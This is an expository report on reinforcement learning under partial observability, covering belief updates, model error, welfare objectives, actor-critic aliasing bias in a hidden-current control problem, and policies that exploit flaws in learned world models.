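# Partial observability, model error and the objectives of reinforcement learning agents

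## Hidden states, beliefs and welfare objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being told which action was right. Researchers have built backgammon players, juggling robots and controllers for packaging lines this way.

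Most real agents can't see everything relevant about their environment, though the simplest theory assumes they can. A robot's camera does not show what is behind a door, and a chemical test on a well can miss contamination. Such an agent acts on beliefs that may be wrong, so it can fall far short of its goal even when its designers specified that goal correctly. This matters most when the goal is to make people better off, because the mistake then harms people.

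### States, actions and rewards

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives some indication of the state of the environment and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward.

The Markov decision process (MDP) puts this into mathematics. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

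V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total of undiscounted rewards in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

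The discount factor γ is part of the objective, because changing it can change which action is best. In a small environment from the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, an action that brings reward early is worth 16.2 at γ = 0.9, and one that brings reward later is worth 59.0. At γ = 0.2, the action with the earlier reward is the better choice in the same environment.

### When the state is hidden

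A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation o instead of seeing the state. A POMDP also has an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Partial observability means that these observations do not determine the hidden state.

The agent can still keep track of what the state might be. Its belief b assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, given everything it has observed and done. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

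b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops the agent. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although its observation has not changed, the agent now has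 good reason to think it is in cell 4, because from cell 2 it would probably have reached the goal by now.

A correctly computed belief contains all the information from the agent's past that is relevant to the future. The agent can therefore treat the belief as a fully observed state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP over beliefs. However, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes exact beliefs as computationally intractable for any problem of reasonable size. Computing them correctly also depends on the agent having the right T and O, which is a large assumption.

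The agent has a world model, its own representation of how states change and produce observations. Model error is the difference between the probabilities in that model and the true ones. The model need not be a separate component. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent which performs close to the optimum on a wide enough range of goals must contain a recoverable model of its environment, even if the agent randomises its actions and observes only part of that environment.

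The basic version of the proof uses bets to estimate p, the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can open with one move and then see that transition at most k times in n attempts, or open with a different move and then see it more than k times. A capable agent will usually open with the move paired with the more likely outcome, so its choice switches at a value of k close to np. Dividing that value by n gives an estimate of p, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An agent's behaviour can therefore imply a world model, whether or not anyone designed one into it.

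### Belief, memory and the bare observation

Many agents keep no belief at all. The crudest alternative is to treat the latest observation as if it were the state. This runs into state aliasing, in which different hidden states produce the same observation and the agent treats them alike. (*Learning What to Memorize* (2021) uses the older name, perceptual aliasing, and credits it to Whitehead and Ballard in 1991.)

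The survey by Kaelbling and colleagues describes a robot trying to get from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two halls that look the same but require different moves. Any fixed rule for what to do in "a hall" takes an infinite number of steps on average, because in one of the halls the robot never gets out. The best memoryless policy chooses at random, going east with probability of about 0.6 and west with about 0.4. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that more knowledge of the right policy would not help. The robot could have perfect instructions for both halls and still not know which hall it is in.

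An agent that treats its observation as the state can do arbitrarily worse than one that sees the state, according to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, two states look identical, and one action always leads to the first state and the other to the second. The reward is R for an action that changes the state and −R for one that doesn't. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state, an agent that sees the state can get a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 10. One that treats the observation as the state and always picks the same action gets an expected reward of 0 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a value of −9. Choosing at random gives a value of 0. The gap grows in proportion to R, so it has no upper limit.

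An agent with a little memory does nearly as well here as one that observes the state. If it remembers only its last action and alternates, it guesses on the first step and earns 1 at every later step, for a value of 9. An agent that keeps a belief about the state also reaches 9, because each action has only one possible destination and the update formula therefore gives a single state probability 1 after one action.

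Keeping a belief requires a model of transitions and observations. An agent that uses memory can do without one by storing recent observations and actions, or training a neural network to summarise them, and learning by trial and error how to act on the result. But memory may lose the uncertainty that a belief keeps. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises the memory systems of language model agents for storing conclusions drawn from noisy evidence as settled facts. Kaelbling and colleagues make a similar point about agents that track only the most likely state. Such an agent would behave identically whether it was 51% or 99% sure of that state, and would never stop to gather information, for example by reading a map.

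There is also a limit to how much memory can help. In the game of Battleship, an agent that sees only whether its last shot hit can gain a lot by remembering where it has already fired, but remembering cannot show it where the ships are. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Battleship and other tasks, including mazes and simulated robots, with 30 training runs per setting. Three algorithms that learn what to remember all did better than agents that used only the current observation, but worse than agents with more information about the state.

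In a popular older set of robot tasks, where the designers hide either positions or velocities, agents with memory and partial information often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. The type of neural network affected scores more than the missing information did. A gap in scores between two agents is therefore poor evidence by itself of how much hidden information lowers performance.

### Three things that can come apart

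The objective as written is a rule, made up of the reward function and the discount factor, that assigns a score to any course of events. The value the agent computes for a policy is its expected score under the agent's own world model and beliefs, while the value the agent achieves is the policy's expected score in the true environment.

When an agent plans, it can compare policies only by their computed values, and it picks the policy with the highest one. The computed value agrees with the achieved value if the model is right, but otherwise the two can differ by any amount, and the agent may have no sign of this when it chooses. This can happen even with a well-written objective, so rewriting the reward function would be the wrong fix.

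### Welfare objectives

A welfare objective scores outcomes by how well off one or more people are. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that with one person, the usual criteria all amount to maximising that person's utility, a number for how well off the person is. With several people, the designer has to choose a social welfare function, a rule that combines their utilities into one number.

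Three such rules recur in the literature. The utilitarian rule takes the mean or the sum, which rank policies identically when the population is fixed. The Nash rule, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, takes the product. The egalitarian rule takes the minimum, so only the worst-off person counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) connects this idea with Rawls's theory of justice.

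Welfare objectives can rank policies differently even in simple cases. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that gives two people utilities of 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. The first policy has the higher mean, 5 to 4, but the second has the higher product, 16 to 0, and the higher minimum, 4 to 0. The product and the minimum can also produce different rankings. Utilities of 9 and 3 have a higher product than 4 and 4, 27 to 16, but a lower minimum, 3 to 4.

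Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat all three as settings of one formula, the generalised p-mean of n utilities:

Wₚ(u) = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. A lower p gives more weight to whoever has least. Small changes in p can produce very different policies. In a public health example where staff can reach only some of a programme's members, Kim and colleagues computed policies that treated age and education groups quite differently.

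A welfare objective that uses the geometric mean can average utilities before or after taking it, and the order can change which policy is best. Suppose a policy gives everything to one of two people at random, so that the utilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. Each person gets 0.5 on average, and the geometric mean of those averages is 0.5. But somebody gets nothing in every outcome, so the average of the geometric means is 0. Fan and colleagues prefer to average last, and would choose a policy that reliably gives each person slightly less than 0.5 over the random one. An agent under partial observability averages over hidden states as well as future chance events, so the order matters whenever the hidden state determines who gains.

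### A water supply

A single decision is enough to show how a wrong belief damages a welfare objective. An agent controls the water supply of a village. Everyone drinks the same water and everyone's utility is the same, so the mean and the minimum agree and the choice between them drops out. (The product does not apply, because the payoffs below include a negative number.)

An agent must decide whether to open a water supply that is unsafe with probability 0.2. Opening it is worth +1 if the water is safe and −20 if it is not. Treating the water first is worth 0.5 either way. Before deciding, the agent runs a test that reads either "clear" or "warning". Safe water reads "clear" with probability 0.9, and unsafe water reads "clear" with probability 0.4. The agent's world model has the correct probability for safe water but uses 0.05 for unsafe water, so the agent greatly overestimates how reliably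 the test detects unsafe water.

Suppose the test reads "clear". The probability that the water is safe and the test reads clear is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the water is unsafe and the test reads clear is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The true probability that the water is unsafe, given a clear reading, is therefore 0.08/0.80 = 0.10. The agent does the same calculation with its own figure and gets 0.01/0.73, or about 0.014.

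| Reading | How often | True chance of danger | Agent's belief | True value of opening | Value the agent computes for opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.014 | −1.1 | 0.71 |
| Warning | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −11.6 | −13.8 |

After "clear", the agent opens the supply because its estimated value for opening, 0.71, exceeds the 0.5 from treatment. The true expected value of opening is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. After "warning", the agent correctly treats the water.

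Averaged over all readings, an agent that could see the hidden state would open the supply when the water is safe and treat it when it is not, for a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. An agent with the same test and the correct model would treat the water after either reading and get 0.50. The agent with the wrong model gets 0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.78. It computes a value of about 0.66 for its own policy, more than any policy could achieve with this test.

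The shortfall from 0.90 to −0.78 has two parts. The loss from missing information is the value with full observation minus the best value obtainable from the actual observations, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The loss from a wrong model is that best obtainable value minus the value the agent achieves, here 0.50 − (−0.78) = 1.28. Correcting one number in the agent's model would recover all of the 1.28, but only a better test would recover any of the 0.40.

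The loss in the two-state problem from Singh and colleagues divides in the same way. The value is 10 with full observation, 9 for the best policy without it, and −9 for the fixed action. Missing information accounts for 1 point of the loss, and the other 18 come from a wrong model, because an agent that treats the two states alike behaves as if there were only one.

An agent with the correct model treats the water whatever the test result, so the test is useless to it. Without the test, the mistaken agent would also have treated the water and earned 0.50. Because it misinterprets the result, having the test leaves the village worse off.

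The loss also isn't proportional to the model error. Opening the supply makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 0.024, and after a clear reading the agent's belief falls below that threshold only if its model puts the false-clear rate under about 0.088. An estimate of 0.10 would therefore be badly wrong but cause no loss, while an estimate of 0.08 would cause the full loss of 1.28.

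The direction of the error also matters. In the reverse case, where the test is excellent (0.05) but the agent thinks it is mediocre (0.4), the agent treats water that it could often have opened safely, and loses about 0.16. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in simulations of agents that must decide how often to consult a sensor. Agents that underrated the sensor's accuracy checked too often but stayed safe, while those that overrated it checked less and succeeded less often, though an extra reward for gaining information partly made up for this.

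Over many steps the errors can compound, and there is a limit on how far. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, study an agent that uses a wrong model both to plan and to update its beliefs. Under certain smoothness conditions they prove that

loss from a wrong model ≤ 2γLΔ/(1 − γ)² + 2L Σₜ γᵗ E[ W(zₜ, ẑₜ) ]

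Here Δ measures how differently beliefs evolve under the true model and the agent's, L measures how sharply the best achievable value changes with the belief, and W(zₜ, ẑₜ) is the distance at step t between the correct belief and the agent's. The first term bounds the loss from planning with the wrong model, and the second bounds the loss from holding the wrong belief. The first contains the square of the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by 100. The actual loss can be smaller than the bound, as the harmless figure of 0.10 in the water example shows.

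*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) shows, for a class of problems in which the agent knows O but has to estimate T, that the error each past update contributes to the current belief shrinks geometrically with time. An agent that starts from a poor belief can therefore recover as it receives observations. Recovery is harder for an agent whose model stays wrong, because every update adds a new error.

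## A learner that cannot see one part of a linear system

The agent in the water-supply example started with a wrong number in its model. A learning agent can also develop wrong estimates by itself, because it estimates the value of its actions from the same incomplete observations it uses to choose them. It may then settle on a bad policy even when a good one is available to it.

In most environments, nobody knows the best policy available to the agent, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from learning. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) analyzed a small control problem in which equations give both that policy and the one learning converges to. Learning accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total loss in this problem.

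### The critic and the actor

In an actor-critic learner, the critic estimates value and the actor is the policy. Training shifts the policy towards actions that the critic estimates to be more valuable. Without a critic, the agent would have to judge each action by everything that followed it, including the effects of its other actions, so its estimates would be very noisy.

The simplest critic uses one-step temporal-difference learning. It adds the reward from one step to its own discounted estimate of the next state's value, then moves its estimate for the earlier state towards that sum. This works well when the agent sees the state, but it can go wrong under state aliasing.

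*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example with two labelled doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. The agent can switch doors or enter. Once inside, it stays forever, earning 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room. It can act perfectly without memory because the labels identify the rooms. But both rooms are dark and look the same from inside.

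Suppose the agent always enters, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 9 at the treasure door and 0 at the tiger door. A one-step critic values the dark at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so it values both doors at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. At the tiger door, it estimates a value of 4.5 for entering and 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 for switching, so an actor that followed these estimates would learn to enter. Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the true values and the learned ones aliasing bias.

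### The system

Gözel's problem has the same fault in a system of continuous quantities. Its equations could describe a boat trying to hold its position at a mark in an unseen current:

dv = (z + u) dt

dz = (−az − cv) dt + s dW

The agent observes v, the boat's displacement from the mark, and controls u, the speed that the engine adds. It cannot observe the current z, which fades at rate a and so keeps a similar strength for a time of about 1/a. The term −cv pushes the current gently against the displacement, and dW is random noise of strength s. (Gözel writes γ for a, but this report keeps γ for the discount factor.) In the default case, a = 1, c = 0.3, and s is set so that the current has a long-run variance of 0.3 when nothing else disturbs it.

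The agent reads v every h = 0.05 units of time and holds the engine speed constant between readings. It is penalized for being off the mark and for running the engine, at a rate of v² + u² per unit of time. The discount factor is about 0.9975 per step, which gives an effective horizon of about 400 steps.

The policy is u = −kv, where the gain k sets how hard the engine pushes back for a given displacement. During learning, the agent adds random noise of variance 0.09 to its control to explore. It switches the noise off in deployment.

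The critic estimates future cost as a constant plus a multiple of v plus a multiple of v². The coefficient of v² is the curvature, which measures how quickly the expected cost rises as the boat moves away from the mark. The true value functions of this problem are quadratic, so the critic's formula has the right form and any error must come from what the critic can't observe.

### Two gaps

| Controller | Gain | Cost |
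|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller | – | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.649 | 0.2196 |
| Fixed point of learning | 24.79 | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost 10.4% higher than the optimal controller's. Gözel calls this difference the policy-class gap. At the fixed point of learning, where the average update to the gain is zero, the cost is 35% higher than the best memoryless policy's. Gözel calls this second difference the learning gap.

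Even the 10.4% loss is mostly due to the agent's lack of memory. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter, which estimates hidden quantities from past readings. Two successive readings of v, together with the engine speed between them, give the average current over that interval, which is the change in v divided by h, minus u. An agent that remembered one reading and one action could therefore know the current quite well, so very little of the loss comes from information the agent could never have obtained.

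When Gözel made the hidden current change faster, the learning gap grew but the policy-class gap barely changed.

### Why the critic gets the curvature wrong

Once the boat has settled into its long-run behaviour, the average of v² is constant. The engine pushes the boat back towards the mark, so something else, mainly the current, must push it away at the same rate. When the boat is displaced, the current is usually still pushing in the direction that displaced it.

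As a result, v barely changes from one reading to the next. With the best gain, the engine alone would remove about 8% of the displacement per step, and the correlation between successive readings would be about 0.918. The current keeps resupplying the motion, which raises the correlation to about 0.996.

The critic has no term for the current, so it treats this persistence as a property of v itself. Its curvature settles at

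θ = h(1 + k²) / (1 − γC²)

where C is the correlation between successive readings. The top of the fraction is the cost of one step at a displacement of 1, which is 0.186 at the best gain. The bottom is small when displacement seems to last a long time, because the critic then expects to pay that cost over and over again. With C at about 0.996 the bottom is 0.0111, and the curvature comes out at 16.7. With C at 0.918 it would have been about 1.2.

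The critic's curvature is roughly five times too high. Summing the discounted costs that follow each reading, under Gözel's equations, gives a true curvature of about 3.1. Gözel reports 1.11, which would make the critic's figure fifteen times too high, but that value comes from the approximation (1 + k²)/(2k + ρ), where ρ = 0.05 is the discount rate per unit of time. The approximation assumes that the displacement decays without the current renewing it.

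The error arises because the critic extrapolates from a single step. If v kept 99.6% of its displacement at every step, it would have about 92% left after 20 steps. The true correlation after 20 steps is just under 0.6, because by then the current has started to change.

An inflated curvature makes the critic overestimate the penalty for displacement, so the actor learns to counteract displacement more strongly. To a close approximation, the average update raises the gain whenever γθC is greater than k, where γθC represents the critic's estimate of the benefit of a smaller displacement and k represents the penalty for the extra engine use. At the best gain, γθC is about 16.6 and k is about 1.65, so the average update raises the gain above its best value.

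The gain stops rising on average only at 24.79. At that value, the agent corrects 124% of each displacement within one step, so it overshoots. Successive readings are much less similar, so the curvature no longer outweighs the penalty on control. Gözel shows that if the agent could act continuously, the average update would increase the gain forever. If the critic could also observe the current, the gain would settle at 1.649.

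### Where learning stops and what it costs

When h is small, Gözel's equations give a simple formula for the resting point. The product of gain and time step, kh, approaches a number χ that satisfies

exploration variance ÷ current variance = (2 − χ)(√(4 + χ²) − χ) / 2χ

In the default case the left side is 0.09/0.3 = 0.3, which gives χ = 1.29 and a gain of 25.8, close to the exact value of 24.79. This ratio determines χ, so halving the time step doubles the gain, and an agent that can act more often ends up with a more extreme policy. More exploration lowers the resting gain. With less exploration, χ approaches 2, above which the system becomes unstable.

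At the resting point, the gain is so high that the engine speed almost exactly cancels the current, u ≈ −z. The boat hardly moves, so nearly the whole cost is engine use, which is roughly the average of z², or 0.3 in the default case. The exact figure for h = 0.05 is 0.2964. The best memoryless policy has a lower cost because it lets the boat drift a little.

The cost formula holds for almost any kind of current, but the gain formula assumes a Gaussian one. Gözel tested five kinds of current with the same variance and persistence. The resting gain ranged from 8.75, for a current that flips between two values, to 29.88, while the cost in simulation stayed between about 0.28 and 0.30.

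The analysis above describes the average update, but real learning is noisy. Gözel started six runs of the one-step learner at the best gain, with the critic already at its fixed point for that gain. All six drifted away from the optimum, and after 1.2 million steps they had reached a gain of 4.82 ± 0.03. The averaged equations had predicted 6.02. The runs lagged because the critic took time to catch up as the gain moved. They covered only a small part of the distance to 24.79, and there is no proof that such runs ever converge there. The 35% figure applies at a gain of 24.79, not at the gains these runs reached.

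### Looking further ahead

The remedy is for the learner to count the actual costs over n steps, instead of one, and use the critic's estimate only for the costs after that. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) combines the estimates for all values of n in a weighted average, with weights proportional to λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 the learner counts only one step of actual costs. At λ = 1 it counts all of them and never uses the critic's estimates of later states, which removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier, because they include the randomness of every later step.

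*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains that one-step learning treats observations as states, so it finds the correct values for a different environment, in which the current observation alone determines the odds of what comes next. Counting actual costs removes the bias because it does not make this assumption, and it gives the correct values of 9 and 0 in the example with the two doors.

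Both λ and the discount factor γ reduce the weight of distant events, but γ is part of the objective, whereas λ changes only how the learner estimates value. Shortening the planning horizon, which can help an agent whose model is poor, means lowering γ. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the real goal is the undiscounted total reward, γ < 1 introduces bias however accurate the critic is, while λ < 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

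Both effects appear in Gözel's problem, where the critic is badly inaccurate:

| λ | Average lookahead (steps) | Cost at the fixed point | Excess over best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

At λ = 0.999 the resting gain is 1.55, below 1.649. Discounting accounts for the remaining difference, because the learner minimises a discounted cost while the table shows the long-run average. When Gözel cut the discount rate to a fifth of its value, the difference fell from 6.1% to 1.2%.

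Most of the improvement happens between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99. Lengthening the lookahead does almost nothing up to λ = 0.95, a value that Gözel says practitioners widely consider conservative. The benefit depends on how the lookahead compares with the persistence of the hidden current. Across a range of settings, the excess cost fell by half once the lookahead reached between 1.9 and 3.4 times 1/a. By this rule of thumb, no value of λ is safe in every setting. At λ = 0.97, the equations give an excess of 29.6% when a = 1 but only 3.9% when the current changes twice as fast. Gözel has not yet tested that prediction with neural networks.

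### Neural networks and memory

Gözel then replaced the linear policy and the quadratic critic with neural networks and trained them with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. One group of agents saw only the latest reading, while the other saw the last 32, which is enough to estimate the current. Each setting had five runs of ten million steps, and the table gives the median cost in deployment.

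| λ | Equations predict | One reading | 32 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing the lookahead made a large difference, but adding memory made almost none. The 32 readings contained enough information for an agent, in principle, to beat the best memoryless policy and come close to the optimal controller, but training did not produce a network that used it. No run of either group at any λ got below 0.2196.

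The finding about memory is weaker than the finding about lookahead. In Gözel's own earlier program, agents with 32 readings did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 in runs of four million steps. The later experiments used a public implementation that differed in several details, and Gözel has not worked out which differences mattered. The experiments also left out recurrent networks, which learn what to remember. The more successful agents in the tests by Tao and colleagues also learned what to remember.

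Gözel had suspected another cause for the failures at λ = 0.9. The algorithm adjusts its own exploration noise, which shrinks late in training, and Gözel predicted that agents with fixed noise would keep the good policy. None of the five did, although four out of five with the same fixed noise kept it at λ = 0.99. Varying the noise over two orders of magnitude made no clear difference either. (Gözel wrote these predictions down before the runs, but the public code is a single snapshot, so outsiders can't confirm the order.)

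The failed runs with fixed noise ended at costs between 0.344 and 0.360, worse than the cost at the fixed point. In three of them the gain rose, became unstable, and then collapsed towards zero. The theory does not explain these failures. Its equations locate a fixed point but do not show that a real learner will reach it.

### Evidence from other environments

Gözel's exact results cover one small family of systems, and the neural network runs used one algorithm on the same problem. Older experiments suggest that lookahead also helps on other problems. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested a learner called Sarsa(λ) on four problems with hidden states. Sarsa(λ) has no separate actor but uses λ in a similar way.

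In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid and sees only the eight squares around it. With λ = 0.9, it learned a memoryless policy that takes a total of 416 steps from all 46 starting squares. An earlier exhaustive search had shown that no memoryless policy can do better, though an agent that knew its position would need only 404. In a simulated office with noisy sensors, the learned memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 44.6% for an earlier method that tracked beliefs about the hidden state but only approximated the best plan.

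Values of λ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best in all four problems. This surprised Loch and Singh, because the standard advice for hidden states was to use λ = 1. The result fits Gözel's view that the lookahead a learner needs depends on the environment. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* follows up with a version of the algorithm that cuts off the lookahead after a fixed number of steps and can also find the best memoryless policy.

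Memory helped a great deal in another of these problems, a small maze where the agent sees only whether there are walls to its left and right. The best memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step. When Loch and Singh let the agent remember one earlier observation, the same algorithm earned 0.112. They checked all 1,048,576 policies of that kind and confirmed that the algorithm had found the best one. Gözel's runs therefore don't show that memory is useless to this type of learner.

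Another way to deal with a biased critic is to train in a simulator and let the critic see the full state, even though the actor can't. This is possible since the agent no longer needs the critic once training ends. Lambrechts and colleagues proved that giving the critic the full state removes the aliasing terms from a bound on the learner's error, though another term in the bound may grow.

When the hidden state is unavailable even in training, Allen and colleagues train two critics with different values of λ. The critics give identical values if the observations are as good as states, and almost always disagree in a broad class of partially observable problems. Their disagreement is therefore a warning sign of partial observability, and an agent can compute it from its own experience. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce this disagreement. These agents often did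 significantly better than similar agents with a single critic, and never did worse.

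## Policies trained inside an imperfect learned model

Gözel's learner gained its experience by acting in the real system. Many agents instead learn a world model from recorded experience and then practise inside it, because real steps can be slow, expensive or dangerous, while imagined steps require only computation. But practice inside a model also rewards policies that succeed only because of the model's mistakes. An agent can therefore choose a policy that ranks higher in its world model than in the true environment, a problem called model exploitation.

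### A game learned from pixels

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a small game based on the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

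Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom played at random and trained two neural networks on the recordings. A vision network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learned to predict the next frame's numbers from the current numbers, the player's action and its memory. It also learned to predict whether the player was about to die, so it could generate whole games without the Doom software.

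An evolutionary search then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely in these imagined games. The search tried many variants of the controller and favoured those that survived longest. The controller took the compressed frame and the recurrent network's memory as input.

The memory supplies some of the information missing from a single frame, such as which way a fireball is moving. In a car racing game, where the controller trained in the real environment, giving it the memory as well as the compressed frame raised its score from 632 to 906.

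In early Doom experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move to put it out. Neither trick works in real Doom. The controller could find them because it had access to the memory that generated the imagined game. Inside the model it therefore observed the full state, whereas in real Doom the same memory is only a guess about the game engine's hidden state.

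Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the simulated games to make the model's errors harder to exploit. Their recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much the samples vary.

| Temperature | Score in imagined games | Score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
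| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the learned model, but in real Doom it did slightly worse than random play, which scores 210. At 0.10, this was mostly because the controller never learned to dodge, rather than because it exploited flaws in the model. The network had too little randomness to generate a fireball, whatever the controller did.

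At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it beat the best earlier entry's score of 820 in the real game. At 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that the controller learned less from it. Someone who chose the temperature by the imagined score would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst real score of the five. Finding that 1.15 was better required tests in the real game.

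The model also failed to keep track of how many monsters there were, but this didn't matter much, as the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 still played well. The vision network reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls in detail but failed to reproduce important road tiles in the racing game. It had learned to compress images without any information about which details affect the reward.

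### Practising and planning in current systems

Random play was enough for Ha and Schmidhuber because the game is simple. In harder environments, an agent reaches some situations only after it has become fairly good, so a model trained on random play has no data about them. Newer systems therefore alternate between real and imagined experience. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, describes how the agent DreamerV3 trains a recurrent model on real experience, then uses imagined runs to train an actor and a critic. DayDreamer, a version for physical robots, keeps collecting new experience with its latest policy. If the policy has learned to rely on a mistake in the model, it fails in reality, and data from that failure helps correct the model.

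An agent can also use its model to plan. At each step it predicts the results of several action sequences, takes the first action of the one with the best predicted result, and then observes the real environment again. Errors in the model distort the choice of the next action in planning, whereas in imagined practice they carry over into the policy and value estimates the agent learns.

Both methods require choosing how far ahead to imagine. Each prediction is the input to the next, so small errors can build up. Another survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) describes a compromise used by the MBPO algorithm, which starts many short imagined runs from states the agent actually visited. Longer runs would let the agent learn about more distant consequences but would also give it more chances to exploit the model.

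Partial observability also means that several futures may be consistent with what the agent has seen. A model that predicts a single future can represent only one possibility for what is behind an obstacle. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead learns a distribution over possible futures, so a planner can consider several of them when an important part of the scene is out of view.

*World Models* (2026), a broad survey of the field, still lists exploitation as a central concern.

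### When two policies change places

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of exploitation. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π when the environment follows the transition function T. Two transition functions T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the true environment and T′ is the agent's model, then π is the better policy but the agent prefers π′. The agent in the water-supply example also misranked two policies. It ranked opening the supply after a clear reading higher than always treating the water, though the error there was in the observation function rather than the transition function. The definition depends only on how policies are ordered, so a model that overrated every policy by the same amount would not be exploitable.

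The main theorem applies to any policy set that contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from that policy's. On such a set, two transition functions are exploitable unless they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

A designer might hope for a model that is only coarser than reality, so that it sometimes rates two policies as equal when one is better but never puts the worse one ahead. The theorem rules this out on rich policy sets. This is a stronger result than the obvious fact that two models that rank policies differently must disagree about some pair, because that disagreement could consist only of ties.

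It also implies that if there are reversals anywhere among the policies that depend only on the current state, there are some among the nearly optimal policies and some among the nearly deterministic ones. The reversals therefore can't be confined to policies that nobody would use.

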